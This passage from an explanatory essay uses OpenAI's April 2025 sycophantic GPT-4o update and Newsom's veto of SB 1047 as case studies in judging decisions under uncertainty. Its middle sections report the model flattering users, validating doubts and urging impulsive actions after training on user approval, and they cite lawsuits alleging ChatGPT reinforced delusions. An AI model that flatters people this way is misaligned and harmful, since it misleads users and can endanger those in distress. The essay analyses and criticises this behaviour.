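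Judges should apply the same standard to the government, which had a stake in the matter. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. These delays were much shorter than OpenAI's, and the agency had to check the claim first. But if a serious attacker had been using the hole, those days would have mattered too. The review criticised the government's procedures because they were not designed for this kind of novel incident.

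In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response to it. The condemnation was fair regarding the 29 days. It was plausible regarding the June run, but needed more evidence than ministers had made public.

Luck would matter more under some of the government's planned laws than others. One proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence, for companies whose AI model does something harmful that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A company would have to be at fault to be guilty, but an equally careless company whose model happened to do no harm would escape. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. It could do so without a disaster having happened, so it could penalise Boyd as well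 as Ames.

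## Two AI decisions judged step by step

Unlike the stories of Ames, Boyd and Drew, the records of real decisions leave out facts that a judge needs. Two decisions that are better documented than most are OpenAI's release of a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in September 2024. Neither OpenAI's accounts nor Newsom's veto message gives a probability of harm, so a judge has to compare expected effects without figures and admit where that can't be done.

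### OpenAI releases an update and withdraws it

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version, and it finished on Friday. Users quickly complained that the new version praised whatever they typed, a behaviour researchers call *sycophancy*. When one user jokingly proposed a cafe serving soggy cereal, the model replied that the plan had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

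OpenAI published the fullest official account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It explains that models learn partly from reward signals, which score their answers and make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked useful alone, had weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy. Besides flattery, the company was worried about the model "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

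Whether the launch was wrong ex ante needs to be settled before the other three verdicts in the first step. OpenAI's admission that the launch was "the wrong call" is good evidence that it regretted the launch, but weaker evidence that it should have known better on the Thursday. The company wrote this a week after the release, and its explanation begins with the words "Looking back". A company that had made a reasonable decision and been unlucky might have written much the same thing.

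The second step, whether the outcome may add to the blame, can wait. Judges who believe in resultant moral luck can add blame for the outcome only after they have found a fault and know what harm this update did.

### What OpenAI knew by April 24

OpenAI must have approved the launch by Thursday, April 24, so only evidence from before then counts. The company says its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour "generally looked good". It had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, warned that this one "felt" slightly off.

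None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests among them mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

The evidence conflicts on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Employees knew the update as HH. According to a member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three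 employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate. Staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack even if the word never appeared in the test results that reached whoever approved the launch. The difference matters because an executive who hears "it flatters people too much" knows what to test, but can do little with "it feels slightly off". The employees spoke months later, when their memories may have shifted, as people's memories of their predictions about Nixon's trips did. OpenAI wrote its account during a public embarrassment. The dated Slack messages would probably resolve the conflict, and an inquiry should ask for them first.

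Any judgment of the decision to overrule the testers should also take into account how often they had objected before. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the testers had felt uneasy about all of them and the others had turned out fine, overruling the testers again was fairly reasonable. If this was their first objection, it deserved much more attention. Neither account gives the number of false alarms.

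### Launching compared with waiting

OpenAI describes its choice as one between launching the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". A reviewer would add at least two more options. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days while someone wrote a rough test for flattery, or offered it first to volunteers who would say in their own words what they disliked. In its May account, the company said it planned to use an opt-in "alpha" phase like this for some launches. It could have thought of this before the failure, since software companies have long tested products on volunteers.

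Waiting would have delayed a model that users in the A/B test preferred and that the engineers had been trying to make better at science and coding. But neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a deadline or a rival's launch that would have made a short delay damaging.

The possible harm is harder to assess. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem. With so many users, even a slight change in how the model answers people in distress would affect a lot of people. OpenAI later said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. But it could undo the release within about a day, so it was taking a smaller risk than a company that publishes a model for anyone to download, though a rollback doesn't help someone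 who has already acted on bad advice.

Nobody has published figures for how much a delay would have reduced the chance of harm, how bad the harm would have been, or how large the downsides of waiting would have been. The fourth step's comparison still favours a short delay, because its downsides look small and the testers' worry concerned a product that hundreds of millions of people used. A long record of false alarms from the testers could reverse this, as could evidence that a quick test would have missed the problem. A quick test seems unlikely to have missed it, given that ordinary users noticed it almost at once, although that is easier to say now.

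### What the launch changed

If OpenAI had held HH back, users would have kept the late-March version, which staff called GG and which users got back after the withdrawal. The short-run counterfactual is therefore unusually clear. The launch replaced GG with HH for about four days, and users received more flattery and worse advice than they otherwise would have. By the counterfactual standard, the launch was a mistake over that period.

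The contrast was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Withholding HH would have prevented the worst of the behaviour but not all of it.

The answer could be reversed over a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy and that the failure made them urgent. The company also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. If it had quietly shelved HH, the tests might have come later, and GG might have stayed in use with fewer people questioning it. Nobody knows whether this benefit outweighs the harm of those four days. OpenAI would deserve no credit for it anyway, for the same reason that Drew gets none for finding a flaw during a delay meant to suit a trade fair.

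OpenAI made the separate decision to go back to GG with more information. By the Sunday it had seen the complaints about HH. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI told the public that the restored version was more balanced, which was true compared with HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by returning to a version older than GG.

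That choice may have mattered more than the launch, because it affected users for far longer than four days. Judging it would require knowing whether an older version was ready to use, how much less sycophantic it was, and whether anybody at OpenAI argued for it. None of this information is in the public accounts.

### Which harms belong to the update

People have since blamed ChatGPT for much worse things than flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The investigation doesn't establish that the April launch caused all these cases, because it covers a period of months and the reporters don't attribute the cases to HH.

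In the best-known case, Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and their complaint dates his death to April 11. That was two weeks before the HH update, so the update can't have contributed to it. If an earlier version of GPT-4o did, the decisions to judge are the ones OpenAI made about that version.

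In February 2026 a court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product. In April a federal judge declined to pause a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that this suit focuses on whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, while a case in the state courts focuses on the killing of his mother.

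Florida had already sued in June, and more suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general, all filed on one day, and five by private plaintiffs. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

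By December 1, 2026, the San Francisco proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported the same day that it was still an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, so these claims remain allegations.

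Most of the lawsuits, as the lawyers describe them, concern ChatGPT or GPT-4o in general. To connect a particular injury to the April launch, someone would need records showing that the injured person was talking to HH during those few days, and a reason to think that GG would have answered differently. A ruling that GPT-4o was defective would reveal a lot about how OpenAI designed it, but wouldn't show that approving HH was the mistake. A victory for OpenAI wouldn't clear the people who approved HH either, since the plaintiffs could lose just for failing to prove what caused an injury.

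The update annoyed many people and embarrassed the company, but whether it did anyone lasting harm isn't established. A judge who believes in resultant moral luck therefore has weak grounds for adding much blame.

### How well OpenAI reasoned

The sixth step's questions give a more definite result. The first question is whether OpenAI looked for evidence that could have changed its decision, and the A/B test was poor evidence of that kind. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test then measured whether users gave it a thumbs-up, which version they preferred and how they used it. A model that had learned to please people would do well on this test whether or not it was good for them. Anyone who knew how OpenAI had trained the model could have seen this before the launch. The automated tests didn't have this weakness, but they didn't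 measure sycophancy.

OpenAI can't easily excuse the missing test by saying the danger was unimaginable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI acknowledges that its own staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. Launching the model without testing for a behavior the company had ruled out in writing is close to a textbook case of culpable ignorance.

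The company consulted people who might disagree, and says it overruled them because users liked the model. That reason doesn't answer the objection. If the testers' complaint was that the model tried too hard to please, they would have expected users to like it. It isn't known whether anyone gave the testers this reason at the time, or replied to them at all.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to HH daily, and the rate at which users returned had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI says it tracks this because people return to things that are useful, but people also return to things that flatter them, and the company benefits either way. Someone with no stake in that measure should have reviewed the launch.

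Some of this criticism should be softened, because OpenAI had several layers of checks, and letting any tester's unease stop a launch would have had drawbacks too. OpenAI also withdrew the update quickly and explained the failure in some detail, which counts in favour of its response. But the case against the process would be just as strong if users had loved HH and nobody had complained.

It is less clear how much blame any individual deserves. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say who made the final decision or what that person had read. If the decision-maker never saw the Slack discussion, most of the fault may lie with whoever designed the review, perhaps months earlier, without a test for sycophancy.

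### Newsom returns a bill unsigned

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), its main requirements were that developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

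Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, didn't deny the danger. He agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California couldn't afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. His objections were to this bill:

- It covered models according to how much money and computing power went into them. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".
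- It ignored how people used a model. A large model would face strict standards even when doing something basic, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive.
- It might hold back innovation that benefits the public.
- It didn't rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Of the first two objections, one is that the bill covered too little and the other is that it covered too much. Both can be true, because a rule based on model size can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless uses of large ones. But they suggest different remedies. A second law could have covered small models while SB 1047 stayed in force, whereas only a change to SB 1047 itself could have eased the burden on harmless uses.

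Newsom could no longer ask for amendments because the Legislature had finished its session. He could sign the bill, let it become law without his signature, or veto it. He could also sign it and ask the Legislature to fix it the following year, an option he doesn't discuss in his veto message.

The first two steps are easy to settle here because nobody has traced an injury to the veto. There is therefore nobody to compensate and no harm that could add to anyone's blame. The useful question is whether the veto was wrong, and voters may also want to know what it shows about Newsom's judgment.

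### What people expected in 2024

Supporters thought the bill would make companies take precautions before a disaster. Wiener, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, complained of a history of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety. Opponents feared that it would hamper innovation. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), they included Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support. Except for the researchers and campaigners, nearly all of these supporters and opponents had a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to look at their arguments and give little weight to how many of them took each side.

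To compare signing with vetoing, someone judging the decision in September 2024 would have had to estimate three things. The first is how much the bill would have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, so part of what the bill required was happening anyway. The blogger thezvi, a critic of the veto, read the bill as mostly requiring companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. If that is right, the bill would have been easy to follow, which weakens the worry that it would have harmed innovation. It also weakens the case for the bill, because a company with a vague policy could have complied without becoming much safer. Much would have depended on how strictly the attorney general and the courts interpreted the rest of the bill.

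The second is the bill's downsides, including useful models that companies would have delayed or never built. The third is the chance that California would soon pass a better law if Newsom vetoed this one. He promised to work on legislation with experts, and Axios reports that he named the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li as one of them. Because the governor signs the state's laws, his promise was some evidence that a better one would follow, but nobody could be sure that another bill would pass.

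Newsom also pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing guidance on national security risks. Relying on it was an obvious risk at the time, because a presidential election was five weeks away and a new administration might change the institute's purpose. The next administration did rename it and change its emphasis, but only the foreseeable risk of that change can count against Newsom.

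Serious people disagreed about all three estimates in 2024, by enough to support either signing or vetoing the bill. Someone who thought the bill would prevent little harm and that a better one was likely should have favoured the veto, while someone who thought that dangerous models might arrive within a year, and that laws are easier to repair than to pass, should have favoured signing. The expected-effect standard doesn't settle whether Newsom was wrong unless somebody can narrow those estimates using evidence from before the veto.

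### A year later: SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. During that year, the expert group he had convened published a report whose recommendations included more openness from developers and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the safety frameworks discussed in the sixth step, follow them, and report serious safety incidents, or face fines.

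The new law keeps the part of SB 1047 that thezvi considered central. It leaves out the duty to be able to shut a model down, and it has no equivalent of the power to hold developers liable for the harm itself. One could call the veto a success because California ended up with a law that the governor and many companies could accept, but critics could just as easily call it a year's delay followed by a weaker law.

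Neither description shows whether the veto was right in 2024. Newsom kept his promise, which is modest evidence that he meant it when he made it. But SB 53 wasn't an option when he vetoed SB 1047, so he chose only an uncertain chance of something like it and can't take credit for choosing SB 53 over SB 1047.

SB 53 also bears on Newsom's first objection. Like SB 1047, it identifies the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It drops the training-cost test and adds one for the company's revenue. If a threshold based on size was reason enough to reject SB 1047, it is odd that Newsom accepted one in SB 53. He could reply that SB 53 requires less of companies, so misclassifying a model does less damage. That is a fair answer, and it suggests that the burden of SB 1047's duties troubled him more than its threshold did.

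### Could a later event condemn or vindicate the veto?

Suppose a large AI model causes a catastrophe in California next year. Many people will say that Newsom could have prevented it. The disaster would show that the danger was real, but he had said so himself. It would condemn the veto ex post only if SB 1047 would have averted it, and to find that out an inquiry would need to know:

- whether the bill would have covered the model and the company;
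- which safeguard the bill would have required that the company didn't have, given its own policies and SB 53;
- whether the company would have obeyed, and whether the safeguard would have worked;
- whether SB 1047 would still have been in force by then, or whether a court, Congress or a later Legislature would have removed it.

The last item is the most difficult because other people would also have acted differently if Newsom had signed. Companies might have sued or lobbied in Washington, other states might have copied the bill, and Wiener would have had no reason to write SB 53. Anyone judging his decision has to compare two sequences of events but can observe only one. With GPT-4o, the rejected alternative could be observed, because it was a version of the model that people were using both before and after the launch.

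A catastrophe caused by a small, specialised model would make Newsom look prescient, because he had warned about such models, but it wouldn't vindicate the veto. Neither SB 1047 nor its veto would have done anything about the model. The event would support his decision only if the law would have made people complacent, for example by making legislators unwilling to regulate smaller models after passing it. Evidence for that would have to come from how legislators behave after passing similar laws.

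Several quiet years wouldn't vindicate him any more than they vindicate Boyd. The growth of California's AI industry since the veto is equally weak evidence for the opponents, because it doesn't show how the industry would have grown under SB 1047. Companies' experience with SB 53 is a little more useful. If obeying it turns out to be cheap, opponents probably overestimated in 2024 what the duties it shares with SB 1047 would cost. That still wouldn't show what SB 1047's rules on liability and shutdowns would have cost.

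So a later event could change the ex post verdict, if investigators could work out what would have happened had Newsom signed the bill. It could also lead them to unpublished documents from 2024. But it couldn't change what he had reason to believe when he vetoed the bill.

### The argument in the veto message

The message is a good source for the reasons Newsom was willing to give in public, but a limited one for how he reached his decision. He explains why SB 1047 was imperfect, but doesn't show that an imperfect law would be worse than none for now. Two of his reasons could bear on this, the false sense of security and the harm to innovation. He offers no evidence for either, although the message asks for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science".

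He also doesn't address the best argument for a size-based threshold, which is that new and dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models and that the threshold spares small companies. He replies clearly and forcefully to people who saw no problem at all, but those people weren't urging him to sign.

Newsom may also have had a conflict of interest. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor can legitimately care about companies that employ Californians and pay taxes, but their presence also gave him a reason to find their objections persuasive. Investigators would want his staff's analyses, the list of people he met in September 2024, and any draft that considered signing the bill and repairing it later. If those papers contain a careful comparison, the criticism of the message applies only to his public explanation. Without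 them, a judge can fairly call the published reasoning incomplete but should not call the decision careless.

### Where the standards agree and where they part

OpenAI could easily have tested the GPT-4o update for sycophancy and had good reason to do so. Waiting was therefore the better option under the expected-effect standard, and the decision to launch was poorly reasoned under the reasoning standard. The counterfactual standard leads to the same judgment for the four days that HH was in use. Over a longer period it may lead to a different one, because it counts whatever OpenAI learned from the failure in the company's favor.

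Each standard requires different evidence to judge the veto. The reasoning standard can be applied to the public veto message, which has visible gaps in its argument. But a weak argument can support the right choice, so those gaps don't show that signing the bill had better expected effects. Judging that requires estimates on which informed people disagreed. The counterfactual standard requires even more evidence, including evidence of how companies, courts and legislators would have responded to a law that never took effect.

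| Decision | Standard | Result | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch | Expected effects | A short delay or a trial with volunteers was probably better | Moderate; a long record of false alarms by the testers could reverse it |
| GPT-4o launch | Counterfactual | Worse than keeping the March version for about four days; unclear after that | Firm about the flattery; weak about serious harm and long-term effects |
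| GPT-4o launch | Reasoning | Poor, because OpenAI had no test for a known problem and relied on users' approval | Firm about the company's process; weak about any individual |
| SB 1047 veto | Expected effects | Unsettled | Firm that the public evidence doesn't decide it |
| SB 1047 veto | Counterfactual | Unknown; the visible differences are a year's delay and a lighter law | Weak, and likely to stay so even after a disaster |
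| SB 1047 veto | Reasoning | The public explanation is incomplete | Moderate about the message; weak about Newsom's private deliberation |
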